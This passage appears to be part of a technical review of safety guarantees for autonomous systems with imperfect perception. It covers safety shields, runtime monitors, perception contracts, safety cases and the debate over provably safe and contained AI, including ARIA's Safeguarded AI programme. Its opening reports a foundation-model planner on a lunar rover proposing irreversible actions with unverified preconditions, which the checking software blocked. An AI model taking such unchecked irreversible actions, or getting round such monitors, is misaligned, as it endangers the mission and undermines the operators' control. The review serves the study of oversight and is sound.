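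The physics simulation used a real foundation model as the planner. In 58 runs with AKR, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unverified precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The software blocked all 23. With FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous. In 17 of 19 cases, verification took a single 5.7-second reading of a serial number.

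AKR also completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with unexpected problems, while two conventional systems with prewritten procedures completed none. This comparison somewhat overstates AKR's advantage. After engineers diagnosed the problems and revised the procedures, one conventional system completed four of the six missions it retried, and the other completed all six. The mission clock also stopped while the foundation model was computing, which took a median of 744 seconds per run. On a real rover, that delay could use up most of the time before Earth sets.

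The definition of a hazardous action leaves out some permanent failures. Picking up and placing an item count as reversible, but the rover dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts and couldn't pick them up from the ground. Five runs with AKR ended because of a dropped item. The theorem also covers only the preconditions that engineers have listed, so the rover wouldn't verify one they had forgotten.

The guarantee depends above all on the sensors used for verification. If the rover misreads a serial number, the software records the false result as knowledge and may approve an irreversible action based on it. In the physics simulation, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72%) were wrong. The error rate was 0.57% for serial numbers and 4.69% for whether the gripper held an item, although the second figure comes from only 64 readings.

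Huang and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by corrupting observations at random. They found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. Most errors did no harm because they didn't affect a precondition of an irreversible action. But the errors in these trials were independent, and the simulated sun stayed 12 degrees above the horizon. A lower sun could cast a shadow that makes the rover misread the same label every time, so a second reading wouldn't reveal the mistake.

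## How far can guarantees be extended to imperfect perception?

The lunar rover's guarantee requires every conclusive measurement to be correct, but a neural network that interprets camera images will sometimes be wrong. Researchers have developed several ways to guarantee safety despite such errors, and each relies on a different assumption about the errors.

Most of the experiments use TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay on the taxiway and not turn too far from the line.

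### Shields that ignore probabilities

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives a learning agent a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states the system could be in, regardless of how likely each one is. Before the agent starts, software looks for supports from which some policy avoids unsafe states with probability 1, which is a decidable problem, as explained earlier. These supports form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it, whatever the sensor reports, is also in the winning region.

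As long as the model includes all possible movements and readings, the true state is always in the support. The shield keeps the system in the winning region, where no support contains an unsafe state, so the system never enters an unsafe state, whichever allowed actions the agent chooses.

The guarantee holds even while the agent is learning and picking actions at random. Carr and colleagues also gave an agent the belief support without the shield. It still made unsafe choices, because without a shield it could learn that an action was dangerous only by taking it.

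As with almost-sure safety in general, the shield needs only a list of possible transitions. If the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, the list must include every transition that can occur, and extra ones only make the shield more cautious. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list must be exact, because the shield might otherwise rely on a route that doesn't exist. The shield can't force the agent towards the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will reach it with probability 1. There is no limit on how long this may take.

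Finding the winning region takes the most computation, because a model can have a huge number of supports. Junges, Jansen and Seshia avoid listing them all in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020). Their method works backwards from the goal, using a solver for logical formulas to find simple policies that safely reach the goal or a support already in the region. It adds the new supports to the region and repeats the search. The method can handle models with billions of supports. It may miss part of the winning region, and the shield is then still safe but blocks more actions than necessary.

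*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the neighbouring states the agent could enter from it, so the shields fit together at the boundaries. The paper reports that agents stayed safe in environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

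Faster computation doesn't help if the sensor can make almost any error. In the earlier corridor with two unsafe ends, the robot must take a step every turn and starts somewhere in cells 2 to 9. If its position sensor is never off by more than one cell, the shield can always find a safe action. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6, and alternating left and right steps is safe from all three. A reading of 2 means it is in cell 2 or 3, and a step right is safe from both.

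Suppose that one reading in a million is a random cell number. Every reading is then possible in every cell, so the first reading removes nothing from the support. The support still contains cells 2 to 9, so a step in either direction might be fatal and the shield blocks both. After a reading of 5, the robot is still almost certainly in cell 4, 5 or 6, but the support cannot represent this.

### Estimating error rates from labelled data

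*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the probabilities that the support-based shield discards. It assumes that engineers know exactly how the system moves but have to estimate its perception errors from labelled data, such as images taken from known positions. For each true state, they count how often the network gives each output and calculate a confidence interval for that output's probability.

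Suppose the network is shown 200 images of one position and mistakes ten of them for the next position. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. The interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which Scarbro and Mangal chose because it is valid for any number of images. If the network never makes some other error on the 200 images, the interval for that error runs from zero to 1.8%. A support-based shield depends on knowing which errors are impossible, which data of this kind can't show.

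The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs, so engineers must estimate 256 probabilities. They can be 95% confident that all 256 intervals are correct if each has at most a 0.05/256 chance of being wrong, or about 1 in 5,000. Meeting this requirement makes the intervals wider. For an error that never occurred in 200 images, the upper limit on its probability rises from 1.8% to 4.5%.

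### Updating a range of beliefs

If the engineers knew the exact error rates, the shield could calculate a single belief with Bayes' rule. With intervals, different possible rates give different beliefs. The shield therefore stores the lowest and highest probability that each state could have, and updates these limits after every action and reading:

1. It applies the model of motion to all beliefs within the current limits.
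2. It multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the new reading in that state, which may be anywhere in its interval.
3. It rescales each result so that the probabilities add up to 1, and finds the new lowest and highest probability of each state.

The number of corners in the exact set of possible beliefs can grow exponentially over time. Scarbro and Mangal use linear programming to enclose this set in a simpler one. The simpler set may contain beliefs that can't arise, so the shield may block an action unnecessarily, but it never allows an action it would block if it used the exact set.

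To decide which actions to allow, the designers start with a shield for a system that can see its true state. This shield lists, for each state, the actions that keep the system in a safe set with probability at least γ. For a given belief, an action's score is the total probability of the states in which it is on the list. The new shield admits the action if

(lowest score over all beliefs in the set) ≥ β,

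where β is a threshold that the designers choose.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change into each other. We can call them "clear" and "blocked", and suppose that the system can advance safely only if the way is clear. Before the reading, the probability of "clear" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then reports "clear". According to the data, this report has a probability of 0.65 to 0.95 when the way is clear and 0.10 to 0.50 when it is blocked. The only other report has a probability of 0.10 to 0.30 when the way is clear and 0.60 to 0.80 when it is blocked. The two probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so the ranges for the "clear" report shrink to 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.4.

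Let b be the earlier probability that the way is clear, and let w₁ and w₂ be the probabilities of the report when the way is clear and when it is blocked. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

bw₁ / (bw₁ + (1 − b)w₂).

This is lowest when b and w₁ are as low as possible and w₂ is as high as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

lowest: (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

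highest: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

If the threshold β is 0.5, the system may advance, but if β is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the middle of every range would calculate a probability of 0.727 and let the system advance in both cases. A support-based shield would block it in both cases, because an obstacle is still possible. A second "clear" would raise the lowest probability to about 0.67, which is enough for the system to advance when β is 0.6.

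This calculation doesn't cover repeated errors like those in the earlier glare example. The method lets error rates change from step to step, but only within their intervals. Glare could raise the chance of a second false "clear" to almost 100%, above the interval's 40% limit.

### Results in four simulated tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields on TaxiNet and three other tasks. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid but receives only three different readings. In CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. In Refuel, a robot has to avoid hitting obstacles or running out of fuel, but its readings don't directly show either danger.

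The experiments compared the interval shield and the support-based shield with three others: one that checks up to 500 sampled beliefs, one that uses a single belief based on estimated error rates, and one that considers only the latest reading. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck because the shield blocked every action. The remaining runs finished safely. Each result covers 200 runs of 15 to 30 steps, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. For shields with a threshold, the table shows results for the threshold that led to the fewest failures.

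| Shield | TaxiNet, 16 states | Obstacle, 50 states | CartPole, 82 states | Refuel, 344 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Not feasible |

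The support-based shield completed no runs on TaxiNet or Obstacle. On TaxiNet, its winning region was empty, so no policy could stay safe with probability 1 from any support. The failures don't contradict the shield's soundness theorem, because the theorem's conditions weren't met. Scarbro and Mangal built the shield's model from the estimated error rates, but the simulated sensor could also make errors absent from the data. On CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so every shield that could run did well.

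The interval shield's advantage is clearest on Obstacle, where it failed about a third as often as the single-belief shield but got stuck in four runs out of five. The evidence is weaker on TaxiNet. In a further test that varied the width of the intervals, the interval shield's lowest failure rate was 27%, with 19.5% of runs getting stuck, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the single-belief shield.

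The ranking changes when thresholds are chosen to maximise the number of safely completed runs. The single-belief shield then completed 63% of runs on TaxiNet and 42% on Obstacle, compared with 53% and 31% for the interval shield. On Refuel, the shield that considers only the latest reading completed 97% of runs and never got stuck, but the other 3% failed.

Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the error rates that would cause the most failures. With the worst rates they found, the interval shield failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs and got stuck in 34.5%. They tried only 100 sets of rates, with five runs each, so worse rates may exist.

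Computing time is a bigger obstacle. On TaxiNet, the interval shield took an average of 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 for the sampled version and less than 0.01 for the single-belief shield. The interval shield was too slow for CartPole, which has only 82 states. The sampled version ran on all four tasks but has no guarantee, because it may miss the belief in which an action is most dangerous.

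### Conformal shields

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The set should contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that would be acceptable in every state in the set.

Conformal prediction determines how large the set has to be. Engineers take labelled images that the network hasn't trained on and score how badly it does on each one. A common score is one minus the probability the network gives to the true state. With 825 images, the engineers sort the scores and use the 785th lowest as a cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true state is equally likely to have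 any rank among the 826 scores. The set therefore contains the true state with probability at least 785/826, or just over 95%.

This argument requires no model of how images arise, but it does require the labelled and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change the probability of the whole sequence. In a moving aircraft, each action affects which image comes next, and a shield changes the actions. Labelled images from an unshielded aircraft may therefore come from a different mix of positions than new images from a shielded one.

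Scarbro and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest collecting new images with the shield in use, recalculating the cutoff and repeating the process. They leave open whether this would establish a safety guarantee, as a question for future work. The safety theorem they prove applies only to systems with perfect perception.

They simulated a small wheeled robot with a camera on a taxiway, in place of the aircraft. They placed it at random positions to collect 5,500 images and used 15% of them to set the cutoff. PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, then calculated the probability of failure over runs of up to 30 steps.

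The conformal shield generally reduced failures compared with a shield that trusted the network's single estimate. But higher confidence levels produced larger sets of possible states, and often no action was acceptable in every state in the set. The robot was more likely to complete a run than with the ordinary shield at 95% confidence, but less likely at 99% and 99.5% because it got stuck so often.

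Scarbro and Mangal later compared this method with their interval shield, using the same simulated perception data and no distribution shift. At 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs with the conformal shield failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, none got stuck but 75% failed. At its safest setting, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. A conformal set doesn't show which of its states is most likely, and the conformal shield also ignores earlier readings, so it has less information for choosing an action.

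### Working out what perception must deliver

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, begin by calculating which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe, without analysing the network itself. Their model contains only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and it allows the network to output anything. They divide the aircraft's position and heading into a few ranges and check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. An algorithm then traces backwards from unsafe states to find the output sequences that could lead to them. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive requirement on perception that guarantees safety.

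A requirement of this kind is a perception contract. If perception meets it, the rest of the system is safe. For example, suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points between about 12 and 35 degrees to the right. One of the generated requirements allows the network three answers in this case:

- The aircraft is to the right of the line and points to the right.
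- It is to the right of the line and points straight ahead.
- It is near the line and points to the right.

Only the first is correct, but the controller turns left in all three cases, so the other two do no harm. Engineers can use such requirements to train and test the network, but they can't prove that it meets them for every image, because nobody has a complete mathematical model of the camera, the weather and the lighting.

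Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also turn the assumption into a runtime monitor that checks the network's outputs. The monitor doesn't have access to the aircraft's true position. At the start, when the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the monitor accepts any output that makes the controller steer straight. One such output is "left of the line and pointing right", which is wrong but harmless.

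The monitor is small. In the coarsest version of the model, the monitor has seven states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 303 possible outputs, the monitor has 301 states, and the algorithm took about 82 seconds to generate it.

The seven states correspond to the combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. The model has a fixed starting point and each command has exactly one result, so the commands, and therefore the aircraft's position, can be worked out from the outputs so far. The guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, because the monitor uses the model rather than the camera to locate the aircraft. The guarantee therefore requires the aircraft to move exactly as the model predicts. If a gust of wind pushed the aircraft to one side, the monitor would check later outputs against the wrong position.

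Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used PRISM to calculate how likely its outputs were to violate the assumption. The probability of at least one violation approached 1 as runs got longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. Within the model, an aircraft with this monitor never leaves the taxiway. But on a long enough run, the monitor will almost certainly reject an output, and the aircraft then needs a fallback, such as stopping.

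### New policies and new conditions

Labelled data may stop describing a system for two reasons. A new policy may take the system to different states while the error rates in each state stay the same, or new conditions, such as rain or a scratched lens, may change the error rates. The methods differ in which of these changes they can tolerate.

| Method | What it assumes | New policy | New error rates |
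|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based shield | The model lists every possible reading in each state | Still valid | Valid unless a new kind of error appears |
| Interval shield | Each state's error rates lie within the intervals | Still valid | Valid only within the intervals |
| Conformal shield | New data are exchangeable with the labelled data | May fail | May fail |
| TaxiNet monitor | The model of the controller and the aircraft is exact | Needs a new monitor if the controller changes | Still valid, but may reject more outputs |

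A simple example shows how a new policy can undermine a conformal shield. Suppose the set contains the true state for 99% of images taken near the centre line but only 60% of images taken near the edge. If 10% of the labelled images are from near the edge, the overall figure is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951,

which meets a 95% requirement. If a new policy spends half its time near the edge, the figure falls to 79.5%, although the network and the weather are the same as before. The 95% was an average over all positions, and the errors were concentrated in the most dangerous ones.

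An interval shield avoids this problem because it has separate error rates for each state, but this works only if the states are detailed enough. In the coarsest TaxiNet model, all positions between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side of the line belong to the same range. If the network makes more mistakes at 7 metres than at 3, a policy that steers closer to the edge will raise the average error rate for that range, just as a change in weather can.

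Scarbro and Mangal designed the intervals to give some protection against changes in the error rates, but an interval's width depends on how much data the engineers have, not on how much conditions may change. With ten errors in 200 images, the interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, so the guarantee still applies if rain raises the error rate to 8%. With 1,000 errors in 20,000 images, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval runs only from about 4.7% to 5.3%, so the guarantee no longer applies in the same rain. Collecting more data in good weather therefore makes the shield less cautious, but also makes its guarantee more likely to fail in bad weather.

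Engineers could widen the intervals, but they would have to decide how much error rates might change, and they can't learn that from images taken in good weather. They could also collect labelled images in the rain, but these would cover only the conditions they thought to include.

### From one step to a whole run

The thresholds in the interval and conformal shields apply to single decisions, but operators need to know how likely a whole trip is to be safe. Suppose that a system has a 0.99 probability of staying safe at each step, provided it has been safe so far. The probabilities then multiply, and after 100 steps the result is

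0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

By Scarbro and Mangal's safety theorem, if the intervals contain the true error rates, the system stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. The intervals estimated from the labelled data are correct with a probability the engineers choose in advance, such as 95%.

In the four tasks, γ is 1, so the bound is βᴴ. On TaxiNet, with β at 0.95 and 20 steps, it guarantees a safety probability of 36%, while 66% of the simulated runs avoided failure. On Obstacle, with 25 steps, the bound was 28%, and 94% of runs avoided failure. The gap arises partly because the bound assumes the minimum score β at every step, even when the shield calculates a much higher one.

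The condition "provided it has been safe so far" is essential, but the published proof omits it at one step. The bound can therefore fail if a system can leave the safe set and return. Suppose a robot has a hidden number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. At the first step, the only available action briefly takes the robot out of the safe set if its number is 1. At the second step, the only action does the same if its number is 2, and so on. At every step the action is acceptable with probability 0.9, so a shield with β = 0.9 allows it. The formula gives the robot at least a 35% chance of staying safe for all ten steps, but the actual chance is zero because the robot leaves the safe set once, whatever its number.

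The bound is correct when failure is permanent, as it is in the four simulated tasks. When failure isn't permanent, engineers can still add up the risks of the individual steps, but the result is weaker. For example, a 1% risk per step adds up to 100% after 100 steps, which guarantees nothing.

Per-step bounds weaken even when perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield accepts a risk of at most λ at each decision and the system never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

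1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, both values from the experiment, this limit is about 96%. The shield judges an action's risk by looking several steps ahead. Looking further ahead may make a particular system safer, but it doesn't improve the bound.

A support-based shield doesn't have this problem, since a probability of 1 at each step is still 1 after any number of steps. To guarantee 99% safety over 100 steps by multiplying the per-step probabilities, the other shields need a probability of about 0.9999 at each step. If such a shield had to make each decision from a single reading, its sensor could be wrong only about once in 10,000 readings. To show this with 95% confidence for one state, engineers would need to test the sensor on about 30,000 labelled images of that state without an error.

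## Are guarantees that depend on unverifiable assumptions worth having?

An engineer can test a sensor on 30,000 images, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the images. Every guarantee about a physical system depends on some assumption that no proof can establish. AI safety researchers disagree about how much such guarantees are worth, and the dispute has become important because some of them want proof to be the main basis for trusting powerful AI systems.

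### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only dependable way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. However capable a system is, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in the Metamath language. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and people would have to trust only the specification and the checker.

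Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips to run only programs that carry a valid proof, and DNA synthesizers to start only with a proof of safety.

They argue that only a proof is enough by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every world that fits the axioms. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. This reasoning works for a computer if the axioms describe its every state and step. For a machine with sensors, the lack of a proof shows only that some world that fits the axioms is unsafe, and that may not be the real world. If the axioms put no limit on the stop-sign car's sensor error, nobody can prove that it is ever safe for the car to accelerate, even if its sensor is perfect.

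One of their proposed applications is a chip with a built-in satellite receiver that would work only in permitted places. A proof could establish that the chip never runs when the receiver reports a forbidden location. But forged satellite signals could make the receiver report a permitted location when the chip is in a forbidden one, and the chip would then run without violating the theorem.

Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably valid sensors" as an open problem. They suggest comparing several sensors and using cryptographic signatures. A signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but the reading can still be false, because a camera pointed at a photograph of an empty road will sign that image too.

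### Can a model of the world be accurate enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. People are too complicated to model precisely, so it can list a set of ways they might behave, and the proof must cover all of them.

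The 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a proof based on current physics would still matter once physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to this kind of worry. Current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and the specification can require the system to stay within those limits.

Biology is a harder case. Critics argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an artificially reduced set of genes. A model of the body would also need accurate starting data. In 2024, researchers published a detailed map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes.

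The best reply is to prove a narrower guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no model of the body. However, the proof would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of starting data. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data and treating the remaining uncertainty cautiously. Some shields already treat uncertainty this way, and they sometimes block every action.

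To the general charge that the world is too complex to model, they reply that a model can include its own probability of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. A 99% guarantee for that hour requires ε below about 1 in 3.6 million. As with the bound for interval shields, ε must also hold at each step given that the model has been right so far.

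Finding a value for ε is the greater difficulty. Engineers can measure how often known errors occur, but they have no data on faults that nobody has seen or thought of. An attacker can also create the situations in which the model is wrong, so an average error rate may greatly understate the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

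They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works in one situation, and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every situation the specification includes.

Defenders of such guarantees argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but different approaches rely on different assumptions. For example, a road test needs no list of possible sensor faults, because any fault that occurs during the test can affect the result.

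### Safe cars "modulo assumptions"

Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, takes a middle position. He accepts that any proof about a physical system depends on a model, and describes what a self-driving car could still achieve with three components:

- A verified operating-system core rules out certain software faults and guarantees a maximum computing time.
- A proof shows that the car obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules intended to ensure that the car never causes an accident.
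- Ordinary reliability engineering provides the failure rates of the sensors.

A neural network can still do the driving, with a verified shield to enforce the rules.

This scheme doesn't require proof that the sensors work. If the car never causes a crash while its sensors are right and the other assumptions hold, the probability that it causes one is at most the probability that at least one of those conditions fails. An engineer who measures one serious sensor failure per million trips can use that rate directly in the calculation.

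Manheim also limits what safety means. The car must not cause a crash, but it can't prevent another driver from hitting it. He treats attacks on its sensors similarly, pointing out that nobody blames human drivers for missing a stop sign that someone has removed. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but the people in the car are in danger whoever is to blame.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich commented on the post that engineers have traditionally used failure rates for components such as brakes and landing gear, but that perception is harder to treat this way. A perception system has to recognise when it faces something new, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee it will. Manheim agreed that safety in an open world can't be proved in general, but maintained that his narrower claim still holds. Dietterich then suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions"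 and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions, and Manheim changed his title accordingly.

Another commenter objected that a car could obey RSS with working sensors and still crash if the road was slippery or the software misunderstood its layout. Manheim answered that reliability engineering should cover slippery roads and braking. The failure rate in his calculation must then include every way the car's picture of the road can be wrong. A failure rate for the hardware alone would not have included the unstable labels in the Uber crash in Tempe.

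### Why ARIA turned to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and originally directed. At first, ARIA aimed for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. A "gatekeeper" AI system would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems.

The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected leading AI developers to produce most of the necessary capabilities anyway. He also wanted to extend the programme's tools to software and hardware verification. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical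 applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. Existing projects on physical applications will continue until their scheduled end.

Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she gives two reasons for the change: AI has advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither is that researchers tried and failed to model the physical world, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right. But it does mean that the programme's first demonstrations will avoid the hardest part of the dispute. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, which can inspect data packets directly, while a car has to infer the position of a stop sign from an image.

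There is good evidence that proofs about software can hold in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This result shows that the software was hard to hack, but not that the helicopter's instruments were accurate.

Dalrymple now describes the aim of the programme as containment. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he compares an unsafe AI system to uranium in an engineered vessel. The AI system writes software inside the container and proves that the software meets certain criteria, and people take out and use only that software. The proof therefore has to cover a small program rather than the AI system that wrote it.

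Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Someone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them, a problem that critics of guaranteed safe AI had raised and that Ammann lists as unsolved. With a DNA synthesizer, the recipient might need to check that the circuits inside match the ones in the proof.

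### What mileage can show

Accident statistics offer an alternative that needs no world model. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving N miles without one is then

e^(−rN).

If a fleet's death rate is r per unit of distance, the probability that it drives a distance N without a death falls to 5% when N is about 3/r. A fleet that drives that far without a death therefore has a rate below r, with 95% confidence.

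Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers on American roads. They used a human-driver rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

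A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without intervention. Dalrymple and colleagues say that such a run suggests a failure rate probably below one per million miles, but 95% confidence in that bound requires about three million miles without intervention.

Less serious crashes are more common, so a fleet gathers evidence about them sooner. In 2025, researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver to a human benchmark for the same areas, and reported far fewer injury crashes. The study comes from the company itself, but it is substantial evidence about injuries. It covers only about a fifth of the mileage in the calculation for deaths.

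Strictly speaking, such evidence applies only to the software that drove those miles. If the thousand-car fleet receives an update every two months, each version drives about 8 million miles, or 3% of the 275 million. Engineers can combine the versions if they assume that no update makes the car worse in some rare situation, but 8 million miles per version is too few to confirm this. They can also replay old recordings through the new software, but the recordings show only what happened after the old software's decisions. A new camera makes the recordings less useful, because the software will receive a different kind of image.

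Some changes to a system require less rework with a proof than with testing. The stop-sign theorem covers any software that obeys the acceleration rule, so engineers can change the software without redoing the proof as long as it still obeys that rule. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to save money over time, since a thorough test programme costs roughly as much for each new system. But if engineers replace the distance sensor, they have to measure the new sensor's errors with or without a proof.

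Traffic can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The car's past driving record would then overstate its safety, and a proof would no longer apply if its model left out the new behaviour.

Test mileage has the advantage of revealing faults nobody foresaw, provided they are common enough to occur during the test. The Airbus A330's filtering error led to one known accident in more than 28 million flight hours. At that rate, 5,000 hours of test flights would have had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing the error.

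### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dalrymple and colleagues call for safety cases with quantitative guarantees and accept evidence from theory, tests or both. A safety case for the stop-sign car might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
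| The car stops in time if the distance error is at most 5 metres | Proof | Whether the error stays that small |
| Larger errors are rare | Tests at surveyed distances | Conditions missing from the tests |
| Two different sensors rarely fail together | Separate designs and software | Shared causes that nobody has identified |
| The brakes are as strong as the model assumes | Brake tests and a runtime monitor | Ice that the monitor detects too late |
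| The car runs the verified software | Checks of the installed program | Faults in the computer hardware |

Assuming that two sensors fail independently can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose both sensors may be wrong together on at most one approach in 100 million. To show this directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million approaches without a double failure. If the sensors fail independently, each can be wrong on one approach in 10,000, and about 30,000 error-free approaches are enough to show that for each sensor.

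But the guarantee then depends far more on the assumption that the sensors fail independently than on evidence. If a shared cause makes both sensors wrong once in a million approaches, the risk is about a hundred times the target. A test of 30,000 approaches has a 97% chance of missing that cause. Engineers can look for shared causes by studying the design, but they can't confirm from so few approaches that they have found them all.

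An argument about sensors can also fail because its evidence supports the wrong claim. More evidence that the A330's air data units fail independently would not have helped, because a single faulty unit was enough to violate the filter's assumption about the timing of spikes.

A safety case might have prevented the accident if it had listed that assumption as a separate claim. Engineers could then have tested the filter with pairs of spikes at different intervals. But a safety case can omit a claim that nobody thought of. Even a correct estimate of the overall risk might not have exposed the fault, because the certification rules allowed accidents this rare.

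Safety cases also go out of date. Dietterich cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that complex systems tend to become riskier over time, often because an organisation cuts its budget or loses experienced staff. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. They also recommend a runtime monitor and a trustworthy backup system, since a self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller in traffic.

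Engineers don't need perfect knowledge to build a useful model. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with a later failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to better engineering theory, though better materials and inspections probably contributed too. Engineers achieved this without proving that any bridge could never fall.

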